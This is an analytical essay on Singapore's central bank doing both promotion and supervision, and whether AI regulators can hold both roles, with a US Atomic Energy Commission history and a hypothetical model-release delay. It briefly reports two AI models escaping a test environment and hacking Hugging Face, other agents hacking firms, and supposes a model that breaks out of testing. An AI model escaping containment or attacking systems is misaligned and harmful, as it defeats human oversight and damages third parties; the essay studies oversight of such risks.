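Since 15 August 2017, the act has required MAS to put its goal of supervising the financial sector ahead of its goal of developing it. The version in force from 2007 to 2010, in Singapore Statutes Online's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1970), listed the four tasks without ranking them. The act still has no rule for resolving conflicts between monetary policy and supervision.

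That conflict is milder in Singapore than elsewhere, because MAS manages the Singapore dollar's exchange rate against a basket of other currencies instead of setting an interest rate. Local interest rates largely follow rates abroad, so MAS could not easily have cut them to save the bank in the worked example. The harder conflict in Singapore is between attracting financial business and supervising it.

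The two aims can also support each other, since reputable firms prefer a well-run financial centre. BIS's *Fostering a sound and progressive financial sector* describes how MAS gave foreign banks more room to expand and lifted a 40% limit on foreign ownership of local banks. MAS reviewed its supervision at the same time and published its supervisory objectives in 2004.

### Two groups with the same leaders

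MAS keeps supervision and development in separate groups, each under a deputy managing director. Central Banking's *MAS shakes up senior management* reported that Ho Hern Shin had been appointed to run financial supervision. The Singapore Government Directory's *Markets and Development Group* listed Leong Sing Chiong as the group's head in 2025. According to The Edge Singapore, Leong's responsibilities included the foreign reserves, the promotion of the financial centre, and financial technology.

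Both deputies work under the managing director, Chia Der Jiun, who runs MAS day to day and answers to its board. One official can therefore settle a dispute between the two groups. The act has no equivalent of the ECB's non-objection procedure or Mediation Panel, which require somebody to put a disagreement in writing.

The *Peer Review of Singapore* (2018), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes how the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) made major policy decisions. A board-level committee called the Chairman's Meeting met every two weeks to approve important decisions on regulation, supervision and macroprudential policy. Its five members were the managing director and four board members who were government ministers. MAS's managers then applied the policies to particular firms. A second board-level committee decided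 monetary policy, and some of its members also sat on the first.

Ministers still lead the board. Mondo Visione's *Changes To Monetary Authority Of Singapore Board Of Directors* (2026) reports that Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and minister for trade and industry, will chair it until May 2029. On a board list that Charltons Quantum published in January 2026, the deputy chairman is the minister for national development, whose ministry decides how much land to release for housing. A rough British equivalent would be the business secretary chairing the Prudential Regulation Committee.

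Staff also move between the two sides. ASIFMA's *Chong Tee Ong* shows that the head of supervision from 2013 had run monetary policy, markets and development. TechNode Global reported that Phua Wee Ling worked in both prudential policy and financial-centre development before taking charge of a group that includes the legal and personnel departments. These moves help each side understand the other, but they also give supervisors a reason to stay on good terms with colleagues who may one day be their bosses.

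Rules on information and money do little to separate the groups. The act makes it a crime for staff to disclose confidential information except in the course of their duties, so it does not stop a supervisor from briefing a colleague in development. MAS decides how much of its profit to pay to the government, so neither function depends on an annual grant or on fees from banks. The act also provides for a Financial Sector Development Fund, which MAS manages and uses to support the industry.

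In *Control over MAS on Choice of Monetary Regime*, Lim (2023), an opposition member of Parliament, asked the government how much influence it had over MAS. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, answered that MAS "is not independent of the Government, but it is independent within the Government". He said ministers did not interfere with monetary or supervisory policy, and that legal independence had not fully protected other central banks from politics. Tan was on the MAS board by January 2026.

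The housing market provides the best evidence for this arrangement. From 2009 to 2017, MAS and two ministries tightened the rules on property eight times, using mortgage limits, taxes on buyers and sellers, and land supply. Private home prices fell by 11.6% between the third quarter of 2013 and early 2017. Ministers backed unpopular measures that a supervisor could not have taken alone, although the ministers had their own reasons to keep homes affordable.

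The FSB found no sign of improper government interference. But it asked MAS to clarify who within MAS was responsible for macroprudential decisions, because the ministers on the Chairman's Meeting had approved specific property measures as well as general policy.

### What the IMF said about the development role

In 2013 IMF staff carried out a detailed review of Singapore's financial system and its regulators, called a Financial Sector Assessment. The IMF's *Singapore* (2013) rated the country's regulation and supervision "among the best globally". But the assessors wanted the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) to make sure that its development role did not compromise supervision, and to consider changing its board to make supervision more independent. At the end of 2013, according to Private Banker International, a deputy prime minister who was also finance minister chaired the board,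 and the minister for trade and industry was deputy chairman.

MAS acted on the first recommendation through the 2017 amendment, which changed the wording of the law. It rejected the second, on the board, which would have changed who makes the decisions. MAS told the FSB that "no action will be taken" because it already had safeguards against conflicts of interest and full operational independence.

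The IMF's *Singapore Financial System Stability Assessment* (2019) welcomed the amendment and concluded that MAS had "so far managed to strike a good balance" between promoting innovation and keeping the system safe. It also reported that neither the recommendation on the board nor one to make MAS more independent when it resolves failing banks had been implemented. Under the act, MAS still needs a minister's approval to impose losses on a bank's creditors.

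The IMF's assessors thought MAS had accommodated the industry too much when its guidelines stopped requiring banks to notify it before outsourcing even critical functions. They wanted MAS to state formally that it could demand notice from a bank that managed outsourcing risks badly. Binding rules on outsourcing by banks took effect in December 2024, more than five years later.

They also found a small but clear failure to separate functions. MAS both operates and supervises the system through which banks pay one another. The head of the department that supervised the system was also MAS's chief cyber security officer, and so sat on the committee that ran it. The team supervising payments had too few staff for its duties, even though MAS has a reputation for being well resourced.

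The IMF's praise is limited in scope, because these assessments test whether a financial system can withstand shocks and exclude the risk of fraud at individual firms. MAS's most serious problems since 2013 have been with money laundering. The 2019 report relied mainly on a 2016 evaluation for that subject, by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force praised Singapore's enforcement but said the country needed to understand better how criminals abroad might use its private banks.

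### How long MAS took to act

MAS promoted private banking, crypto and family offices, and each later caused trouble. The table compares the first known warning with the main response in each episode.

| Case | Early warning | Main response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI Bank | An MAS inspection finds weak controls in 2011 | MAS closes the bank in May 2016 | About 5 years |
| Three Arrows Capital, a crypto fund manager | MAS begins an investigation in June 2021 | MAS reprimands the firm in June 2022 | 1 year |
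| Crypto firms based in Singapore with only foreign customers | The IMF urges MAS in 2019 to bring them under money-laundering rules | A licensing requirement takes effect in June 2025 | 6 years |
| The S$3 billion money-laundering case | Police notice suspicious transactions in 2021 | Arrests in August 2023, MAS fines in July 2025 | 2 years to the arrests, 4 to the fines |

**BSI and 1MDB.** US prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than US$4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, between 2009 and 2015. Some of the money passed through private banks in Singapore, including the local subsidiary of the Swiss bank BSI. MAS's second inspection of BSI, in 2014, found serious lapses, and its third, in 2015, found repeated breaches of the rules and gross misconduct by some staff. By then newspapers around the world were reporting on 1MDB.

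MAS withdrew BSI's licence on 24 May 2016 and fined the bank S$13.3 million. It had not closed a merchant bank since 1984. Switzerland's supervisor took action against the parent bank on the same day. MAS later closed a second bank, Falcon, and by May 2017 it had fined eight banks a total of S$29.1 million. In its annual report, MAS called its response "decisive and unprecedented".

The closure of BSI is good evidence that MAS will hurt business in its own financial centre when a case is bad enough. BSI's parent had already agreed to sell itself to another Swiss bank, and MAS could have left the new owner to fix the problems. But the sale made BSI easier to close, because the buyer could take over its clients. When the IMF called Singapore's supervision among the best in the world, MAS had already known about weak controls at BSI for two years.

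MAS reorganised soon afterwards. In June 2016 it announced a department to centralise enforcement (Hastings, 2016, *Singapore's financial regulator steps up enforcement*). According to The Asian Banker, it also created a department to combat money laundering, work that several departments had previously shared. Both changes gave particular officials a clear duty to pursue wrongdoing, which probably did more to protect oversight than the change in the law a year later.

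Singapore began licensing crypto businesses in January 2020, and about 170 firms applied. In November 2021 Ravi Menon, then MAS's managing director, said Singapore wanted to be a leading centre for the industry, with strong regulation. MAS was selective about licences, and by the end of 2021 more than 100 of the applicants had withdrawn or been refused. In January 2022 MAS told crypto firms to stop advertising to the public.

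Most of the firms that damaged Singapore's reputation were outside the licensing system. In May 2022 the cryptocurrencies TerraUSD and Luna collapsed, wiping out about US$40 billion. The company behind them was incorporated in Singapore, but MAS did not regulate it. Three Arrows, which had invested in Luna, failed the next month. MAS reprimanded Three Arrows for giving false information and managing more money than its registration allowed, but only after a court had ordered its liquidation. In September 2023 MAS banned its two founders from the industry for nine years.

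The IMF anticipated much of this in 2019, when it warned that crypto exchanges operated through networks of companies in many countries and could quickly rearrange them to avoid regulation. It also warned that a failure could harm MAS's reputation even if MAS regulated only the local company. Parliament passed a law in April 2022 to cover firms that served only foreign customers. MAS brought it into effect in June 2025 and said it would rarely license such firms.

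In MAS's defence, international standards for these firms were still changing in 2019, and it was more cautious than many regulators about protecting the Singaporean public. But it acted first where losses would fall on people in Singapore, and took six more years to act on firms that had a Singapore address but took risks with foreigners' money.

On 15 August 2023 police arrested ten foreigners who had laundered the proceeds of online gambling and fraud abroad. Police seized or froze about S$3 billion in cash, homes, cars and other assets. All ten people later pleaded guilty.

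Singapore had been competing to attract rich families. MAS grants tax incentives to family offices, which are firms that manage the wealth of a single family. The number receiving them rose from 400 at the end of 2020 to 1,100 at the end of 2022. The government said that some of the accused might have had links to such offices, so one part of MAS may have rewarded people whose money another part should have helped to keep out. MAS has since tightened its checks on applicants.

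On 4 July 2025 MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million, less than 1% of the value of the assets. The largest fine was S$5.8 million, for Credit Suisse. MAS found that the firms generally had adequate policies but had applied them poorly or inconsistently. Credit Suisse, UBS and the local bank UOB had all paid earlier fines over 1MDB, which had not been enough to make them follow the rules.

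Some of the controls did work in this case, since reports from banks helped to alert the police. The government also let the arrests become an embarrassing international story, whereas an agency or government that cared only about promoting the financial sector would have had reason to handle the matter quietly.

### Whether the structure deserves the credit

The argument for the model is that MAS has done both jobs without a major bank failure. Because MAS is responsible for the whole financial centre, a scandal hurts it just as growth benefits it. A separate promotion agency might bring in dubious firms and leave a regulator to deal with them. MAS could also cite its closure of BSI as proof that supervision takes priority over development in serious cases.

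It is hard to credit MAS's supervisory record to the legal rule that soundness comes first, because that rule dates only from 2017. MAS had already earned the IMF's highest praise in 2013 and closed BSI in 2016. Decades earlier, it had refused a licence to BCCI, whose later failure embarrassed the Bank of England. A similar rule in Irish law had done little to restrain the regulator there.

The rest of MAS's structure does not convincingly explain its effective supervision either. The ECB and the Bank of England have stricter internal separation, and Ireland's regulator had its own board. MAS also has money, skilled staff and political support. The IMF's *Singapore*, a 2013 companion report on how well MAS met international standards, attributed its effective supervision largely to strong government support. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so ministers can expect to still be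 in office when a reckless boom ends. They therefore have a reason to restrain it that many politicians elsewhere lack.

But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the same capable state took five years to close BSI. MAS has been firmest about risks that would hurt Singapore itself, such as a housing crash or a weak local bank. It was slower when foreign money brought in business and most of the victims were abroad. A duty to promote the industry is most likely to influence supervisors in such cases. The pattern could also arise because laundering is harder to detect than a shortage of capital. Swiss banks, under a different supervisor, also handled 1MDB's money for years.

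Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. MAS does not publish minutes of its board or of the Chairman's Meeting, and no public record shows whether the development group ever opposed an inspection, a fine or a licence refusal. The FSB based its review on MAS's answers to a questionnaire and on conversations with officials. Parliament's check on MAS is also weakened because MAS answers to Parliament through the minister in charge of it, who chaired its board at the time of the review.

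A country that copied MAS's law and organisation chart would therefore copy the parts that probably matter least. If its ministers wanted fast growth more than a sound financial system, their seats on the board would give them an easy way to pursue growth.

### Paying for AI and setting limits on it

MAS now both promotes and supervises the use of AI in finance. In November 2017 it launched a S$27 million grant scheme to help financial firms adopt AI and data analytics. In 2023 it committed up to S$150 million over three years to financial technology, and in July 2024 it added S$100 million for quantum computing and AI. The development side of MAS runs these programmes.

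In 2018 MAS issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI, and in December 2024 it published a paper on good practice at banks. On 13 November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents as well as older systems. Boards and senior managers would have to oversee the risks. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems, judge how much harm each could do, and apply controls in proportion to that risk, from development to retirement.

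Ho, the head of supervision, presented the proposals, so one group at MAS pays for AI and another writes the guidance on it. MAS took comments until 31 January 2026 and planned to give firms 12 months to adjust after issuing the final text. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks. If supervisors found an AI system unsafe after MAS had helped pay for it, they would have to criticise a project their colleagues had chosen to support.

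## Could the model serve bodies that both promote and oversee AI?

The EU, South Korea and Britain each have a public body that both helps the AI industry grow and sets and enforces limits on it. None of the three does much to separate promotion from oversight. Central bank rules could make it harder for promoters to interfere in individual oversight decisions. But those rules work partly because many central banks have legal independence and their own income, and these AI bodies have neither. The closest precedent is discouraging, because Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 even though it had separated its nuclear regulators from its promoters in 1961.

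### Three bodies with both jobs

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, which the office helps to enforce. Under the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the office tests general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and investigates possible breaches of the rules on them. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The decision does not rank these aims.

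The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission's department for digital policy and follows that department's annual management plan. The office prepares enforcement decisions, but the Commission makes them. Its operating budget comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, so the Commission pays for enforcement with money meant largely for promotion.

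The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in six units by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and another handles AI safety. The other four work mainly on research, innovation and uses of AI in areas such as healthcare. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit that would use those powers had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

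The first big case came quickly, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by October the office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It is too early to tell whether the office's promotion work will affect the outcome.

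South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, makes the science ministry responsible for both promoting and overseeing AI. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a US think tank that favours light regulation, describes Korea as the first country to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation in a single act. It praises the strategy but calls the regulation blunt and burdensome. The amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) provides for an AI Safety Institute and a presidential council on AI strategy. An outline of the act on the Vietnamese legal site phapluatphattrien.vn lists 14 articles on developing the technology and the industry and 10 on ethics and trust.

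Counting articles is a crude measure, but Korean observers have reached a similar view. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("The Korean AI Basic Act and its limits in social security"), finds that the act combines Europe's emphasis on rights with America's emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry. In its draft of the detailed rules, the ministry promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

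In February 2026 the ministry and the presidential council published a three-year plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) ("Korea AI Action Plan"), to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. One of the plan's 12 fields is "regulatory innovation", and none has safety in its title. When parliament amended the act to add support for start-ups, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said he would make the act a strong partner in advancing the industry, DigitalToday reported. Bae ran LG's AI research before becoming minister in 2025, and his ministry then chose LG as one of five teams to build national AI models with government support. The ministry has also started an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

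Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also both promotes and oversees AI, but its oversight powers are much weaker. Its AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. No statute created it, and it began with no power to compel developers to hand over their models. The department is also in charge of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which aims to spread the use of AI and expand Britain's computing capacity. In July 2025 the department signed one non-binding agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British data centres and the sharing of technical information, including about safety, with the institute.

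| Element | EU AI Office | South Korea's science ministry | UK technology department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal objective | Not separate: both aims, unranked | Not separate: both aims in one act, unranked | Not separate: ministers set both aims |
| Deciding body | Not separate: the Commission | Not separate: the minister | Not separate: the secretary of state |
| Staff and reporting lines | Partly: different units, same director | Partly: an institute studies safety, but the ministry enforces the rules | Partly: the institute has its own staff and leaders inside the department |
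| Information | Not separate: the founding decision has no barrier between units | Not separate: the act has no barrier inside the ministry | Not separate: no law creates a barrier |
| Money | Not separate: an EU fund for digital technology | Not separate: the state budget | Not separate: the department's budget |
| Outside check | Partly: EU courts and auditors | Partly: courts, parliament and auditors | Partly: parliament and auditors |

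All three bodies separate promotion and oversight staff to some extent but have few other safeguards. None has a legal rule that puts safety ahead of growth, like the one Singapore's central bank has had since 2017. The outside checks are general. A court could overturn an unlawful fine, but nobody is specifically responsible for finding out whether promoters influenced overseers. None of the three has to publish even a self-assessment like the one the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Committee writes each year.

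Brussels and London score similarly, but promoters would have to do more in Brussels to get their way. There they would have to stop or weaken a formal decision, which leaves a written record, whereas in London they would only have to discourage the institute from testing a model or publishing the results.

### Proposals for firewalls and new agencies

The most developed proposals concern the European Commission, which writes, enforces and evaluates digital laws and also runs industrial and trade policy. De Streel and Meyers (2025), in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, argue that some of these roles conflict. EU law requires many national regulators to be independent of politicians but gives no such protection to the Commission's own regulatory work. They recommend separate teams inside the Commission for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy.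 A more ambitious version would divide the Commission into a political executive, a regulator and an agency for the internal market. They concede that a reorganisation would take time and might make policies harder to coordinate.

De Streel and Meyers also use the central bank comparison. They propose a European Digital Agency and name the ECB-led system of banking supervision as a possible inspiration. However, they want to copy its joint teams of ECB and national supervisors, not its separation from monetary policy. Their proposal for separate teams inside the Commission is closer to functional separation, but it covers only one of the six elements. When the European Court of Auditors examined the ECB, it did not consider separate staff sufficient.

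Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, and the proposed agency might regulate all three. The think tank that published the work says the supporters bear no responsibility for its contents. It isn't obvious what kind of enforcement the three firms would prefer, since large firms may want it to be weak or simply predictable.

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes taking enforcement out of the Commission altogether. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst. They would turn the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency with power over the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models. Koomen told Euronews (*EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026) that many of the 300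 or more bodies now involved lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently.

Using an existing agency would avoid a long argument about creating a new one. But this agency's main work is managing EU grants, including grants for digital technology. It would have to give up that work or keep the officials who fund AI separate from those who police it, which is the same problem the AI Office has now.

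Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. A few months later, the think tank's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) still recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but not yet for the AI Act. Bruegel reasoned that AI rules are changing too fast, and that moving the enforcers out would deprive the Commission of the people who know what needs changing. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether an EU agency is necessary.

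This is a reasonable argument for keeping expertise close to lawmakers, but not for leaving enforcement and promotion unseparated in the meantime. Enforcers can advise on new rules without answering to the officials who promote the industry. Bruegel also cites studies of competition authorities which found that independence improved enforcement only when governments gave up control in practice. A firewall that exists only on an organisation chart may therefore achieve very little.

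Most of these proposals aim to protect enforcers from trade policy more than from promotion. Both pressures give an enforcer's superiors another reason to go easy on a company. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters examined the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology platforms. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Commission's overall activity under the act rose by 18%, but its formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. This pattern is consistent with the Commission softening enforcement to avoid a trade dispute, but it could also reflect the stage its cases had reached. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

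Italy, Germany and other national governments have resisted giving the AI Office more power for a different reason, which is that they want to keep that power for their own regulators (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). Stricter separation inside the office would not satisfy them.

### What a shared agency offers

Few people can test advanced AI, and governments pay them far less than developers do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from every member state, and reports that its safety unit at one point had no head. Separate agencies for promotion and oversight would have to compete for the same few people, whereas in a single agency an engineer who helps start-ups use a public supercomputer could also help design a safety test.

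A shared pool of experts protects oversight only if the overseers control a fixed share of it. Otherwise, safety tests will be delayed whenever promotion has more urgent deadlines. The ECB's internal auditors had this problem when some of the few posts they had for checking the supervisors were used for other work.

The second attraction is access to developers. A body that can offer land, electricity or computing power can trade them for early access to models, which matters most where the law does not compel access. Britain's agreement with OpenAI is an example. But the developer can also withdraw its cooperation, so an institute that depends on it has a reason to avoid publishing results that would embarrass the developer. Bank supervisors do not depend on voluntary cooperation in this way, because the law obliges banks to open their books.

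A government can also separate functions inside an existing body much faster than it can create a new one. Bruegel expects the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority to need about four years from its creation to become fully operational. An AI agency's remit could be out of date by then. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no provisions on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

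The Commission created the AI Office with a nine-article decision that took effect four weeks later. It could add rules on staff, information and reporting lines in the same way, much as the ECB wrote its own separation rules in 2014. Such rules would be easy to adopt but equally easy to repeal, and they could not take the final decision away from the commissioners.

Putting teams in the same institution does not guarantee that they will cooperate, either. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the platform enforcers, both part of the Commission, have struggled to work together on common problems such as deepfakes. Evaluators of the Bank of England's resolution work found similar problems there.

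### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

Monetary policy and banking supervision both protect the public, one from inflation and the other from bank failures. When they conflict, officials have to weigh one public harm against another. AI promotion directly benefits particular companies, which the same body would also oversee. Those companies know what they stand to lose and can organise to prevent it. Bruegel cites a study of American banks in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them.

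Defenders of promotion can fairly answer the charge of mere favouritism by saying that promotion is also meant to serve the public, through better medicine or higher productivity, and that Singapore's central bank has promoted and supervised the same firms without a major bank failure. But delaying one model's release by a few months seldom affects the public benefits of AI, though it may well endanger an official's deal with the developer. Singapore was also slowest to act where most of the victims were abroad, and harm from an AI model may likewise fall mostly on people outside the developer's host country.

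Central banks also differ from AI ministries in being legally independent. They have this independence mainly for monetary policy, but their supervisors benefit from it too. An AI ministry has no independent function whose protection could extend to oversight, so separating overseers from promoters inside the ministry would leave both under the same politician.

Central banks also earn their own income or charge banks for supervision. The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to pay for their supervision, although the EU already charges the largest online platforms a fee of up to 0.05% of worldwide net income under the Digital Services Act. A similar fee for AI would give overseers money that promoters could not spend. Only a few large developers would pay it, so losing one could leave the overseer short of money unless the law let it recover its full costs from the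 rest.

In a ministry, the minister settles disputes between the two arms and may do so in a conversation that leaves no record. At the ECB, the Governing Council has to put its objections in writing. The Commission is somewhere in between. Its 27 commissioners decide jointly, so the one responsible for promoting AI could be overruled. But the commissioners responsible for trade and industry also vote, which adds more reasons to be lenient.

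### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors and also made the AEC responsible for encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Five commissioners with fixed terms were in charge of both jobs. The president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, which gave them more legal independence than a minister responsible for AI has today.

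In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that is designed to produce more fuel than it consumes and that engineers had little experience with. The AEC wanted the technology and had already offered the project research help and relief from fuel charges.

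That June the AEC's own advisory committee of safety experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could operate safely at that site. The AEC kept the report confidential. Before the AEC had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC issued the permit in August over one commissioner's dissent.

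The AEC argued that the permit allowed the companies only to build the reactor, at their own financial risk, and that they would have to prove it safe before they could run it. Trade unions challenged the permit, but in 1961 the Supreme Court accepted the AEC's argument by 7 to 2. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

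The secrecy is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the accident, which hurt nobody and so does not show that the permit was reckless. A regulator with no stake in the project would have had much less reason to hide its experts' doubts. Congress evidently saw the danger, because in 1957 it required the advisory committee's reports on reactor applications to be public and made the AEC hold hearings on them.

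In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to separate regulation from promotion within the agency. Its regulatory staff had worked under the general manager, who also ran the promotional programmes. The AEC moved them under a new director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. Some critics wanted a separate agency, but few people understood reactors, and many of those who did worked for the AEC or its laboratories. Supporters of a single AI agency also argue today that experts are scarce.

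The reform separated the staff and their reporting lines but left the same commissioners in charge of both functions. It also left safety research with the division that developed reactors. The regulators needed experiments to test whether emergency cooling would work in existing reactors, while the developers gave priority to the next generation of breeders. This conflict was more serious than the shared-service risks at the ECB, because the promoters controlled the evidence that the regulators needed. An AI oversight arm would be in the same position if it had to ask the promotion arm for computing power to test models.

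Emergency cooling then became the subject of a public dispute. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water, and the emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the model core. The AEC issued interim safety rules in June 1971. Critics attacked the rules, and from January 1972 to July 1973 the AEC held hearings that produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript.

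The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, questioned the witnesses at length. Several researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were cautious enough. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules modestly, for example by lowering the temperature limit for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

The doubters worked for the same institution as the regulators, yet their concerns got full weight only after outsiders asked questions in public. That counts against the idea that combining promotion and oversight in one agency automatically gives overseers the benefit of everyone's expertise. But the AEC did hold the hearings and change the rules, so its regulators were not simply serving the industry.

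In October 1974 President Ford signed a law abolishing the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a different agency took over research and development. One reason for the split was distrust of the AEC's double role. Another was that, after the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted a single agency for all energy research. The split was therefore only partly a judgment on internal separation.

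Separating the functions did not fully solve the problem either. The new regulator inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Irish supervisors had likewise brought their deference to banks into a new structure.

The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suggests that legal independence would not be enough to make the central bank model work for AI. The AEC's commissioners had fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but they still leaned towards promotion because the law had made them responsible for an industry's success. The congressional committee that oversaw them also strongly supported nuclear power. The comparison with AI has limits, since the AEC paid for much of the technology itself and no reactor could operate without its licence. AI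 developers depend less on the state, which may make an overseer more anxious to keep their cooperation.

### A hypothetical delay to a model

A hypothetical AI agency has a promotion arm and an oversight arm, and the law lets it delay the release of a dangerous model. Under a deal with the promotion arm, a developer will build a large data centre and reserve a tenth of the centre's computing power for public research. The developer can withdraw from the deal if its next model misses the planned release date. Twenty working days before that date, the oversight arm finds that the model sometimes breaks out of its test environment. It wants to delay the release by 60 working days so that the developer can fix the problem.

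Under ECB-style rules, an oversight board would draft the order, and a council that also runs the computing programme could block it. If the developer had five working days to respond and the board took another five to vote in writing, the council would then have ten more to object under the non-objection procedure. Without an objection, the order would take effect on working day 20.

If the council objected on the last day, the developer could release the model as planned. The council would have to give written reasons, and the overseers could submit a new draft. With mediation, the full sequence could last until day 70, when the model would have been in use for 50 working days. The ECB's emergency rules would shorten the wait, because they allow a provisional decision before the hearing and give the council no more than 48 hours, but the council could still object.

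Under ECB-style rules, the promotion arm would also need permission from the agency's executives to see the test results. Those executives would probably have approved the data centre, so the barrier would be weakest against the people with the most at stake. The ECB can give its economists anonymous figures because it supervises more than 100 banking groups, but removing names would do little in an AI agency, where everyone would know which developer was about to release a model.

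Under rules like the Bank of England's, an oversight committee would have the final say. The agency's head, who signed the data centre deal, would chair it. Two other members would also have promotion duties, and seven of the 12 members would come from outside the agency. After hearing the developer, the committee could settle the matter in one meeting. The outside members could outvote the head, but they would depend on staff to explain how dangerous the escapes were. The minister would have appointed most of the outside members and might already have announced the data centre as a success.

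Under Irish-style rules, the oversight arm would have its own board, which would exclude the agency's head, and could normally order the delay by itself. But Ireland's regulator needed the governor's agreement on matters that affected financial stability. If the AI agency's law had a similar clause for industry-wide matters, a data centre of national importance would qualify. The head could then hold up the order by not answering. Both arms would share documents freely, so the promotion arm would see the test results at once.

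| | ECB-style | Bank of England-style | Irish-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The oversight board drafts, and the council can block | The oversight committee, chaired by the agency's head | The oversight board, with the head's agreement if the whole industry is affected |
| Who sees the test results | Overseers, and promoters with permission | Overseers, and leaders with both roles | Both arms |
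| Working days if nobody resists | 20, or about 2 in an emergency | About 6 | About 6 |
| Working days if promoters resist | Up to 70, and the order may still fail | About 6, and the order fails if they win the vote | No limit |

The times for the British and Irish designs both assume a five-day hearing followed by one meeting. The British design is the fastest because no second body can stall the order. The ECB design is slower, but an objection would leave written reasons that a court or parliament could later examine. The Irish design looks the most independent until it needs the head's agreement.

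Free access to files could still be useful in this case. The promotion arm might know that the developer planned to run thousands of copies of the model in the new data centre, which would make an escape more serious. Under Irish-style rules, the overseers could read that plan, but they might not think to look for it, and the promoters might assume they had already seen it.

The deal could also influence the decision before any of these procedures began. If the testers knew that the country would lose a data centre over a 60-day delay, they might ask for 20 days instead and hope the developer could finish the repairs in time. Nobody would have to object, refuse permission or vote against them, and the file would show that the agency had approved their request in full.
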